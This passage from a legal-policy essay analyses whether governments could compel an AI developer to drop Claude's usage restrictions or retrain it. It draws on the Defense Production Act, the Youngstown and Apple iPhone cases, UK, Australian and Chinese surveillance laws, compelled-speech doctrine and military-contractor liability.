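A president who couldn't find this power in the Act might claim it as commander-in-chief. The main obstacle is Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman feared that an imminent steelworkers' strike would cause the army to run out of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills.

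The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and the Court found no such power in either. Truman's role as commander-in-chief did not let him seize private property at home to keep the factories running.

The Defense Production Act's requisition power was already in force, but the government had not followed the conditions attached to it and told the Court that the procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Justice Black did not accept slowness as a reason for Truman to skip a procedure that Congress had written.

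Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the standard test. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, and weakest when he acts against what Congress wants. Where Congress has said nothing, he is in a "zone of twilight" between the two.

The President would be in a weak position under this test if he ordered Claude retrained. Congress has specified in detail how he may compel companies to supply the military, and in 1953 it chose to let the requisition power lapse. Some takeover powers survive in other laws. For example, Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act lets a president take possession of a plant that refuses a compulsory military order. But Congress wrote that section for factories and mines, and using it to alter a language model would be odd.

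The government could point out that an order for a single military product is more modest than Truman's, which reached a whole industry and put officials in charge of private companies. The D.C. Circuit also showed in April 2026 that judges are reluctant to interfere with how the military obtains AI during a war. That reluctance would help the government most where a statute is ambiguous, as it is about the usage policy, and much less where no statute supports the order.

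### Can a product be both essential and a security risk?

A military can depend on a product and still distrust its supplier, so Hegseth's two threats don't necessarily contradict each other, although Amodei thought they did. For years the US Air Force depended on Russian RD-180 engines to launch spy satellites on Atlas V rockets. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress restricted further purchases of the engines but let the launches continue until an American replacement was ready. Hegseth's designation of Anthropic similarly came with a six-month transition because the department couldn't replace Claude at once, as Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*.

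Whether the threats were consistent therefore depends on what the department feared. If it feared that Anthropic would withhold permission for a lawful operation, either measure would address the problem. An order under the Act would remove Anthropic's power to refuse, while a designation would end the department's reliance on Anthropic, so a negotiator could sensibly threaten to use one or the other.

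If the department instead feared that Anthropic would secretly tamper with Claude, a compulsory order would make things worse, because the company would be training future models under duress for a customer it believed was misusing them. A Pentagon official who defended the designation in Congress said that AI needs continual updates and that the department therefore needs "trusted relationships" with its suppliers, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. That need for trust is as good a reason not to compel a distrusted supplier as it is to drop one.

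Fear of hidden changes became central only later, in court, so Amodei's objection is stronger against the argument the government's lawyers eventually made than against the threats he was answering.

The threat of an order is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's finding that nothing less intrusive than a designation would work. A few days earlier, he had proposed to keep using Claude under a compulsory order. If the department was willing to keep using an unwilling supplier's model, it is difficult to believe that its systems would be safe only without it. Government lawyers could argue, perhaps correctly, that forcing a company to supply its product is more intrusive than excluding it, but that would not resolve the doubt about safety.

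### Has anyone received such an order?

There is no public sign that the government has ever used the Act to make an AI developer drop a use restriction or retrain a model. Grantham-Philips reported in the Associated Press explainer *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that some experts considered the proposed use unprecedented. The department rates so many orders that an AI company's defence contract could easily carry an ordinary DO rating, but the rating would affect only how soon the company did the work.

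The nearest precedent is President Biden's October 2023 order, which relied on the Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. The order left companies free to decide how their models behaved. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Trump has used the Act in 2026 mainly to coordinate companies or pay them. In June he invoked its provisions on voluntary agreements to help expand munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. In October his administration turned to the Act's funding to increase petrol and diesel supplies, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

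Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned the Act from a plan for wartime mobilisation into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, Democrats on the Senate committee that oversees the Act, objected to Hegseth's threat on similar grounds. In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, they said Congress passed the Act to respond to emergencies and protect national security, not to do what he was proposing.

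## Can a company be ordered to write software that removes a protection?

No American appeals court has decided whether a judge can order a company to write software that disables its own product's protections. The courts came close to deciding this in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help it open a locked iPhone. Britain and Australia have since passed statutes that allow some orders of this kind, and the British government has used its power against Apple. Only some of Apple's arguments would help an AI developer, because an encrypted phone protects its owner's data from other people, including the police, while the limits on Claude restrained the customer.

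### What the FBI wanted Apple to build

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and police shot them both dead later that day. The FBI had Farook's work phone, a warrant to search it, and the consent of the county, which employed him and owned the phone. But the FBI didn't know the passcode, and the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

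On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, told Apple to help. She ruled on the day the government asked, before Apple could respond. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to do three things:

- disable the function that erased the data
- let the FBI submit passcode guesses electronically
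- make sure the phone's software added no delay between guesses

Pym tried to keep the order narrow. The software had to work only on Farook's phone, and Apple could keep the phone at its own premises while the FBI worked remotely. Apple could also propose a different technique and tell the government what the work would reasonably cost. The company had five business days to object that the work was too burdensome.

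Apple objected because the software did not exist and its engineers would have to create it. The company estimated in its motion, quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread Apple Response* (2016), that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. That is at most 40 person-weeks, which a company of Apple's size could easily spare.

Apple was more worried that police would keep making such demands, which would require full-time staff in a new "hacking" department, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). It wanted the public to decide the question democratically. It also argued that computer code is speech, which raises a separate constitutional question.

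Prosecutors had told Pym in the US Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to help, but they turned out to be wrong. On 28 March, less than six weeks after the order, the department announced in its *Government’s Status Report* (2016) that investigators had got into the phone and no longer needed Apple. The US attorney credited "the recent assistance of a third party", as quoted in DW's *US unlocks San Bernardino killer's iPhone* (2016).

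Pym then cancelled her February order (US District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016). She never ruled on Apple's objections, so a higher court had nothing to review.

### A telephone company's spare lines

Pym had acted under the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions and agreeable to ...". A writ is a court order. Judges use the Act to carry out their other decisions, for example by ordering someone to help with a search warrant.

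The leading case on technical help is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Telephone Co* (1977). The FBI was investigating illegal gambling in Manhattan and had a court's permission to record the numbers dialled from two telephones. It needed spare lines from the telephone company to do this without alerting the gamblers. The company gave the FBI technical information but refused to lease it the lines. An appeals court sided with the company because it feared setting a precedent that would let judges "impress unwilling aid on private third parties".

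The Supreme Court reversed that decision, by five votes to four on this point. It considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how much the order burdened it, and whether the FBI needed its help.

All three favoured the FBI. The gamblers were using the company's network, and the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. The work took little effort, and the FBI had to pay the normal rate for it. The company could hardly find the recording devices offensive, because it used them itself to check bills and detect fraud. FBI agents had spent four days looking for another way to connect their equipment unnoticed and found none.

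The US Supreme Court warned that judges may not impose "unreasonable burdens", but it had no reason to say what counts as one. The company in that case only had to lease a spare phone line to the FBI, which is far less work than writing new software.

The All Writs Act would have been of little use to the Department of Defense against Anthropic. A judge can use it only to support a matter the court already has power over, such as a warrant or a lawsuit. The department wanted a product on better terms, and Anthropic's refusal didn't obstruct any court order.

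A prosecutor might have a better chance of getting such an order. Suppose agents have a warrant for a suspect's files, and the AI model they use to sort the files refuses to process some of them. The agents could ask a judge to make the developer help. But they could probably sort the files with other software, and then their request would fail the necessity test.

### The refusal in New York

On 29 February 2016, while the San Bernardino case was still open, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused a similar request in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*. The phone belonged to Jun Feng, who had pleaded guilty to a methamphetamine conspiracy in Brooklyn. It ran older software that Apple could already unlock. Apple had unlocked phones for the government at least 70 times, but by then it was objecting. A dozen disputed requests were pending around the country.

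Orenstein's first reason was that the order would not be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The government read those words as allowing any order Congress had not prohibited. Orenstein thought this would let judges give the executive powers that Congress had considered and decided not to grant. Congress had debated such powers for years, and had stated in a 1994 wiretapping statute that it was not authorising police to dictate the design of communications equipment or prohibit particular features.

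Orenstein also pointed out that on the day prosecutors filed their request in Brooklyn, the FBI's director told the Senate that the administration was not seeking legislation. He thought the government would rather get the power from judges in closed proceedings than risk losing an open debate in Congress.

Orenstein then applied the three factors from New York Telephone, in case a higher court disagreed with him about the Act. He found that Apple was not closely connected to the crime, because Feng had used his own phone to commit it. The government argued that Apple still licensed the phone's software to Feng. Orenstein answered that so many products now contain licensed software that this argument would let the government conscript almost any manufacturer. AI developers also license their models, so the same argument could be used against them.

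Orenstein counted both staff time and the loss of Apple's control over its own choices as burdens. He reasoned that an order would override Apple's "decisions about the kind of corporation it aspires to be", which a judge had to respect even if he disliked them, because "that choice is Apple's to make". He also counted the combined burden of all the requests the government had made and was likely to make, since each new order would make the next one easier to get.

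As for necessity, the government had told another court a few months earlier that it had technology for getting into locked iPhones. It now said this technology might destroy the data on Feng's phone. Orenstein found the government's statements too contradictory to rely on.

During the hearing, Orenstein asked whether the government could also use the All Writs Act to make a drug company supply execution drugs against its conscience. The government's lawyer called the question inflammatory. Given time to reply in writing, the government said only that the answer would depend on the law and facts of the case. Orenstein thought that if the government couldn't explain why its argument wouldn't also allow this, the burden on Apple was probably unreasonable. An AI developer could similarly ask whether the Act would let the government make it supply a model that chooses whom to kill.

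In March prosecutors tried again, submitting *The Government's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Application* (Capers, Komatireddy and colleagues, 2016) to a more senior judge. In April someone gave investigators the passcode, and the government dropped the request. Orenstein's ruling therefore remains one magistrate judge's opinion, which other judges are free to reject.

The law professors Robert Chesney and Stephen Vladeck took a position between Pym's and Orenstein's in an article quoted on Patrick Durusau's blog. They would let judges order a company to help the government use weaknesses its software already has, but not to create significant new ones. Under this rule, Apple would probably have lost in Brooklyn and won in San Bernardino. A court that applied this rule to AI might order a developer to turn off a filter it already turns off for other customers, but not to train a new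 model.

An earlier case, The Company v. United States (2003), concerned an order requiring a company to help the FBI listen to conversations in a car through its built-in emergency system. The wiretap statute requires companies to assist, but with "a minimum of interference" with their service. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the FBI because the driver could not use the emergency service normally while agents were listening. Because that reasoning protects customers who want a safety feature to work, it would do little for a developer whose customer wants the feature removed.

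Orenstein accepted that a legislature may require private companies to help the police. Soon after the Apple cases, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein circulated a draft bill that would have made companies provide readable data when a court ordered it. Congress never passed the bill.

### Britain's notices

British ministers can order this under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets them give a telecommunications company a technical capability notice. The notice orders the company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. According to Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal*, it can require "the removal by a relevant operator of electronic protection" that the company has applied to communications or data.

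Even with a notice in place, police and intelligence agencies need a warrant or other authorisation to obtain somebody's data. Before giving a notice, the minister must consult the company and decide that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, must approve that decision. The company can ask for a review and then challenge the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for surveillance complaints. It generally may not tell anyone that it has received a notice.

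The *Washington Post* revealed in February 2025 that Apple had received the notice, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Apple Appealing against UK 'Back Door' Order, Tribunal Confirms*. The dispute centred on Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups, photos and notes so that even Apple can't read them. Without it, Apple keeps the keys and can hand over the data when legally required.

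Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users rather than weaken it. The company repeated that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" to any product and never would, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. An AI developer that received a similar order could also withdraw its product from the country. That would be a serious loss to a government that needed the product, but less of one to a government that mainly wanted the protection gone.

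Apple challenged the notice in March 2025. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. After objections from the BBC, nine other media organisations, five members of the US Congress and others, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal disclosed in April that Apple had brought the claim. The government still refused to confirm or deny that the notice existed, so the tribunal decided to proceed on "assumed facts". Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that, on those facts, the notice applied to iCloud users worldwide and to data well beyond what Advanced Data Protection covers.

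American officials objected to the notice's worldwide reach. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had withdrawn it and issued another limited to British users. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* records that the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. Privacy International and another campaign group, Liberty, continued their own case. Liberty (2026) announced on 4 August that the tribunal had told the two groups about a second complaint from Apple.

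On 19 November 2026, the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), ruled that the government could no longer keep the notice secret because "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The judges put some details in separate judgments that the public can't read.

Judges haven't yet decided whether the UK's notice to Apple is lawful. The notice remains in force, British users still can't turn on Apple's Advanced Data Protection, and a final hearing is expected in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

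The Act defines telecommunications companies broadly enough that the company behind a chatbot might count as one. If so, a minister could try to use a notice to make that company keep its users' conversations readable. It is much harder to see how a notice could make the company train a model to stop refusing military tasks. The power exists to help the authorities obtain communications and data, and a model's refusal to pick a target doesn't block that access.

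### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

Australia's Parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act in December 2018. It gives police and intelligence agencies three ways to get help from technology companies:

- A technical assistance request is voluntary.
- A technical assistance notice orders a company to give help that it is already able to give.
- A technical capability notice orders a company to build a new ability to help. The Attorney-General issues it, and the communications minister has to approve.

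The government may not ask or order a company to build a "systemic weakness" into electronic protection such as encryption, or to leave one unrepaired. The Act defines this as a weakness that affects "a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness that a company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person, but the company must not endanger other people's data.

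The software for Farook's phone might have passed this test, because Pym limited it to one device. Apple would have had a better defence in another part of the Australian Act, which doesn't allow the government to use a capability notice to demand a new ability to remove electronic protection. British law does allow ministers to demand this.

These safeguards might protect an AI developer less than they would protect Apple, because they were written for encryption and passwords, and a trained refusal is neither. The Act also lets agencies ask a company to modify its service for purposes such as investigating serious crime. An agency could conceivably want a chatbot to answer one suspect differently from everyone else. There is no public example of this, and in the Act's first two years police forces reported making only voluntary requests.

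### China's duty to assist

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and much vaguer. Under Article 7, all organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", in a common English translation. They must also protect any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for this help.

The law doesn't list what the agencies may ask for. It doesn't ban requests that would create systemic weaknesses, and it provides no special tribunal where a company can challenge a request. The words "in accordance with law" could be a real limit, but outsiders can't see how the agencies interpret them. A separate 2015 counterterrorism law specifically requires telecommunications and internet companies to help with decryption.

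No one has publicly documented a case of China using either law to make a developer remove a model's safeguards. Companies have to keep such requests secret, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. But the Chinese state may seldom need to make such requests, because developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and an agency can retrain those itself.

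### Is a model's refusal like a lock?

The San Bernardino case resembles the dispute over Claude because the phone's owner was itself a government body. San Bernardino County wanted its own phone opened, just as the Department of Defense wanted fewer limits on a product it was paying for. Apple was defending its other customers, whose phones had the same protection, and its engineers, who did not want to do the work, rather than the county's privacy.

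The burden argument would help a developer most against an order to train a new frontier model, which would take far more work than Apple's 40 weeks. It would help much less against an order to lift a filter, because Anthropic already does that for Mythos 5 customers. The telephone company, similarly, already used the kind of recording device the FBI wanted.

Orenstein's broader idea of burden would help Anthropic even if the government only wanted a clause deleted, because the company sees its restrictions as part of its reason for existing. A judge who counted only time and money would disregard that view.

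Apple's objection that it was being forced to create something new also applies here, but only to an order for retraining. Rated orders under the Defense Production Act raise the same problem of what counts as a new product. Even against a retraining order, Anthropic couldn't make all of Apple's argument. Orenstein criticised the California order for demanding "a brand new product that impairs the utility of the products" Apple sells. A version of Claude without certain refusals, delivered only to the military, wouldn't make commercial Claude less useful.

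The argument that removing a protection for one customer weakens it for everyone needs more adjustment to fit AI. Apple feared that its software would leak, or that police everywhere would want it. Deleting a contract clause creates nothing that can leak, but if a developer trains a model to refuse nothing, a thief who stole the weights could use it against people who had never dealt with the developer. The military can reduce this danger, but not eliminate it, by keeping the model on a classified network.

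The fear of repeated demands applies just as strongly to AI. A government that obtained a model without surveillance limits for its army could want the same model for its police, and other governments would notice and could demand it too. Secrecy would make this worse, because if ministers could secretly order changes to a chatbot that millions of people use, its users would not know whether its answers still reflected the developer's decisions.

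Apple's argument about its customers' privacy mostly doesn't apply to Claude. If Claude refuses to study location data for a military analyst, the department still has the data, and she could use another company's model. The people in the data have a strong interest in stopping the analysis, but one model's refusal protects them much less than encryption protects a phone's owner.

Anthropic also couldn't claim, as Apple did, to be uninvolved, because it chose to supply the military and built a product for it. Apple had only made a phone that a drug dealer bought.

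However, the government would have its own problem because no judge had examined what the department wanted to do with Claude, whereas in both Apple cases a judge had approved the search of a particular phone. An order to allow every lawful use would also cover many uses that nobody had thought of yet.

The government would also have to explain why it needed an unwilling company's help. The FBI told a court that only Apple could open Farook's phone, then opened it without Apple. The department had arranged a replacement for Claude within days, so a judge would have good reason to ask for proof that no other supplier could do the job.

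## If a state can require safety features, can it also forbid them?

A legislature in the United States can probably forbid a safety feature through a general law with an ordinary public purpose. Legislators and regulators have forbidden safety features in furniture, doors and headlights. AI models are a harder case because much of what they do is produce words, and no appeals court has decided whether training a model is speech.

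The symmetry argument starts from existing laws that require AI developers to take certain precautions. If a state can make a developer train its model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, the state has power over the product's design, and that power usually covers removing features as well as adding them. For example, a city that requires homeowners to fence their swimming pools can also limit the height of garden fences.

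On this view, a developer that accepts laws requiring refusals can object to a law forbidding them only by arguing that the particular law is bad. That is awkward for Anthropic, which endorsed California's AI safety law in September 2025, the same month it says the Department of Defense demanded "all lawful uses".

### What the AI laws require

The laws that people usually cite control less of a model's design than the symmetry argument assumes.

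| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Does it dictate how the product behaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Similar to SB 53 | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Companies that put them on the EU market | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Only in part, since the company chooses how to reduce the risks |
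| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in application) | Makers of systems for uses such as hiring | Let a person oversee and interrupt the system | Yes |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Prevent content that encourages suicide, limit sexual content for minors | Yes |

Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework, and California can fine the developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as not following the framework. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could drop a filter without breaking the law. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and would hardly have affected what Anthropic supplied to the military.

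New York's legislature first voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's.

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems, for example with a stop button, which is a safety feature in the ordinary sense. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 243 is probably the closest American example, because an operator can hardly obey it without training or filtering its chatbot to refuse some requests.

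SB 53 and the RAISE Act give the symmetry argument only weak support, because a duty to publish a plan is little evidence that a state may dictate the plan's contents. The argument depends mostly on SB 243 and the European rules.

### Laws that forbid a protective feature

California has banned a safety feature that it once effectively required. From 1975, it required furniture foam to pass a flame test, and manufacturers met the requirement by adding flame-retardant chemicals. Research later linked some of these chemicals to cancer and other harm. California changed the test in 2013, and in 2018 it banned most flame retardants from new upholstered furniture.

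Federal workplace safety rules forbid some locks. Employees must be able to open an exit door from the inside without a key, even if a shop wants to bolt its back door against burglars. The rules make an exception for prisons, where locks are meant to keep people in.

US regulators also kept adaptive headlights off American roads without really meaning to. These headlights, long available in Europe, dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle an oncoming driver. The US standard allowed only separate high and low beams, so carmakers couldn't sell them until regulators changed the rule in 2022.

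Some laws limit software locks. In 2024 Oregon stopped manufacturers of many electronic devices from using software to block replacement parts, although Apple had defended the practice as a security measure. A federal copyright rule lets some outside repairers get around software locks on medical equipment, but leaves manufacturers free to install them. Manufacturers argued that the rule threatened their copyrights, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026).

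Encryption is the closest of these examples to the dispute over Claude. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption, partly because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Netscape sold a version of its popular web browser abroad with much weaker encryption. The government largely dropped these controls in 2000, after years of complaints that they hurt American companies without keeping strong encryption from anyone.

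In most of these cases the state removed one protection to provide another, such as a way out of a burning building. The encryption rules removed a protection against the government itself. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance is also a protection against the government, so the encryption rules are a closer comparison than the fire-exit rules.

### Possible differences between requiring and forbidding

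The fire-exit rule shows that it is too simple to distinguish requiring safety features from forbidding them by saying that the first protects other people and the second endangers them. In the Anthropic dispute, both sides claimed to be protecting people. Anthropic worried about civilians whom an unreliable weapon might kill, and President Trump said that the company's terms put American lives at risk.

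Courts seldom settle such disagreements about ordinary products. In Williamson v. Lee Optical (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription. The Court thought the law might be wasteful, but legislators needed only a rational reason for it. Asking who benefits from a law is therefore a good way to judge whether it is wise, but the answer will rarely make the law invalid.

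It may also matter whether a rule applies to every developer or only one. Justice Robert Jackson argued in Railway Express v. New York (1949) that officials are less likely to act arbitrarily if they must impose the same rule on everyone. A law forbidding all developers to train their models to refuse military tasks would have to overcome opposition from the whole industry, while only Anthropic and its supporters would oppose an order to retrain Claude.

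The Constitution forbids legislatures to punish a named person without a trial, but it sometimes lets them single out a company. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a law that barred Kaspersky's products from federal computers, because Congress was protecting the government's systems rather than punishing the company. A rule's general application is good evidence that it's fair, and Hegseth wanted his "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

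The difference between legislation and executive demands matters more in American law. Legislatures passed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act after public debate. Congress has passed no law saying what a model may refuse, so an official who wants to control refusals has to rely on an older statute for authority.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how US law could restrict dangerous AI, concluded that agencies would need new legislation from Congress to do so, partly because of the major questions doctrine. An agency that wanted to remove safeguards would face the same obstacle as one that wanted to require them. If Congress passed a law forbidding a particular refusal, that law would override conflicting state laws, so California couldn't punish a developer for removing the refusal.

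The last proposed difference is that a company may always be safer than the law requires. That is usually true. The federal vehicle safety statute, for example, describes its standards as minimums. In 1974, after drivers complained about cars that wouldn't start until they fastened their seat belts, Congress stopped regulators from requiring this feature, but carmakers could still install it.

Companies aren't always free to be more careful than the law requires. Makers of generic drugs must use the same warnings as the brand-name product, so a company that discovers a new danger can't add a stronger warning to its own label. It can ask the regulator to change the label for everyone. A legislature can therefore also take away an AI developer's freedom to exceed the law's safety requirements.

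### Is training a model a form of speech?

None of these four differences would stop Congress from passing a general law against certain refusals. The First Amendment might, because it limits the government's power to make people say things they don't believe.

The best precedent for treating a model's character as expression is Moody v. NetChoice (2024). Texas and Florida had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform choosing which posts to show under its own standards engages in expression, much like a newspaper editor. A state may not override those choices just because it wants a different balance of views.

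Anthropic can claim to do more than a platform does, because it trains Claude on values it has written. Claude's refusal to help track protesters could then express Anthropic's view. If the government forced Anthropic to train out that refusal, the company's engineers would have to build a product that expresses the opposite view.

Moody leaves the other side with many arguments. Kagan said the Court was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform's owner still makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and the system decides which posts those are. A developer faces the same question, because it doesn't choose Claude's individual answers and can't always predict them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to hold that the output of Character.AI,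 a chatbot service, was speech.

The older rulings on computer code are also divided. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed with him in 1999 that source code, the version programmers read, can be protected speech. Mark and Scher read the ruling as denying protection to object code, the version machines run, but the panel left that question open. The ruling lost its force as precedent when the court agreed to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, so the rehearing never took place.

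In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against a magazine publisher who had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not what it communicated to programmers.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people produce with it, but not the model's weights. If they are right, it is unclear whether the First Amendment covers retraining, because retraining changes the weights in order to change the text.

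Corley's approach seems more useful than asking whether a whole model is speech. Suppose the government orders three changes to Claude. Making it steer a drone without human approval is a change in function, even though the instructions pass through a language model. Making it argue that mass surveillance is good for democracy is compelled speech. Making it analyse location data falls in between. It would produce a written report, and the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech in Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), but the department would want the report for the same reason it wants a database search.

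This approach doesn't help Anthropic with either of its original restrictions, because deleting a contract term puts no words in Claude's mouth.

### What civil-liberties groups argued

In a June 2026 brief, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026) and four other groups presented the fullest compelled-speech argument to Judge Lin. The groups, which included the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, called the government's demand "classic compelled speech". They argued that Anthropic's employees express their values through Claude's training and usage policy, and that the government cannot make a developer remove its safeguards, just as it cannot make a newspaper print particular articles.

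The groups also argued that national security doesn't lower the constitutional standard. They cited Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), where the Supreme Court applied a demanding standard to a law against helping terrorist organizations. The government won that case, though the groups said little about the result.

Their main example is also weak. FIRE imagined the Pentagon telling Claude to read intelligence reports, identify targets, choose weapons and launch missiles without human involvement, but nearly everyone would call launching a missile an act rather than a statement. The groups had a stronger argument about Claude's written answers, but they relied on a published constitution that Anthropic doesn't necessarily use to train its military models.

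The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, where they filed the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

Anthropic's complaint relied mainly on a claim of retaliation. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) suggests that the company probably had a separate argument under 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. A developer could similarly object to creating a custom model that conflicts with its beliefs. But Colorado had agreed that the designer's websites were expressive, and the Department of Defense would not agree that Claude is. The department could also argue that Anthropic was free to decline the contract it offered.

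Neither court decided whether training is speech. In the ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the protected speech was what Amodei and his company said about their red lines, in private and in public. Judge Lin did not need to decide whether Claude's refusals were also speech.

The D.C. Circuit majority treated training as something that affects how a product works. According to the Associated Press, it noted that, by Anthropic's own account, "the company encodes restrictions into Claude". It also cited occasions when the model had refused government tasks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. But the judges were interpreting a procurement statute, and a later court could agree with them and still hold that ordering a developer to retrain its model violates the First Amendment.

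### What compelled speech would mean for safety laws

If training is speech, laws that require safety features are also open to challenge. FIRE's own brief quotes an article by Gilad Abiri, which says that making AI companies train models on set principles "could be viewed as a form of compelled speech". Abiri was discussing rules meant to make AI more accountable to the public. A developer could use the same argument against a law requiring its model to discourage suicide or warn about medical advice.

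Such laws could survive a court challenge. When a law targets speech because of its content, the government usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A rule against providing working instructions for a biological weapon might pass that test, since the danger is extreme and the rule is narrow. A general duty to make models "safe" or "responsible" would be much easier to challenge.

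An order to remove refusals would face the same test. The department could show a compelling interest in national security, but it would have trouble explaining why it needed to change Anthropic's speech when other developers were offering it models on the terms it wanted. A legislature trying to keep weapons instructions out of every chatbot would have to bind every developer, because one careless developer would be enough to cause the harm. This is the best reason I can find in free speech law for treating the two mandates differently, and it depends on the facts of each case rather than on whether the government adds a safeguard or removes one.

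Laws that only require disclosure raise a different problem. Under Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), courts are lenient when the government makes a business publish plain facts about its product. But in X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise makes it give opinions on a disputed subject by requiring it to describe catastrophic risks. California would answer that a company's testing procedures are facts, which seems right for most of what SB 53 requires.

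### Who answers for the harm?

If a developer removes a safeguard because the government told it to, and somebody dies as a result, the family may sue the developer. Military suppliers' main protection against such suits comes from Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), a case about a missing safety feature.

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch should not have opened outwards, because water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions are met:

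1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the military often has to trade safety against performance, and that juries would second-guess those decisions if they could make the supplier pay. He added that the defence would not cover a stock helicopter ordered by model number, because the government would have made no decision about the hatch.

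If the department bought the existing Claude Gov under an "any lawful use" clause, it would likewise be ordering a stock model. The clause would show that the department wanted permission for more uses, but not that it had approved the design that failed. Anthropic would have to rely on other defences, such as arguing that the military chose to use the model for a task Anthropic had warned against.

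An order to switch off a named filter fits the Boyle defence much better, because the government would have decided about that particular feature and the developer could easily prove that it complied. The defence would still not cover an unrelated fault, such as the model confusing two addresses.

Retraining is harder to fit within this test. An instruction such as "The model must not refuse lawful requests" describes a result and leaves the developer to make thousands of decisions about how to achieve it, so a court might not call it a reasonably precise specification. It would also be hard to prove that the model conformed to the instruction if it still refused occasionally, or became reckless in ways nobody had asked for.

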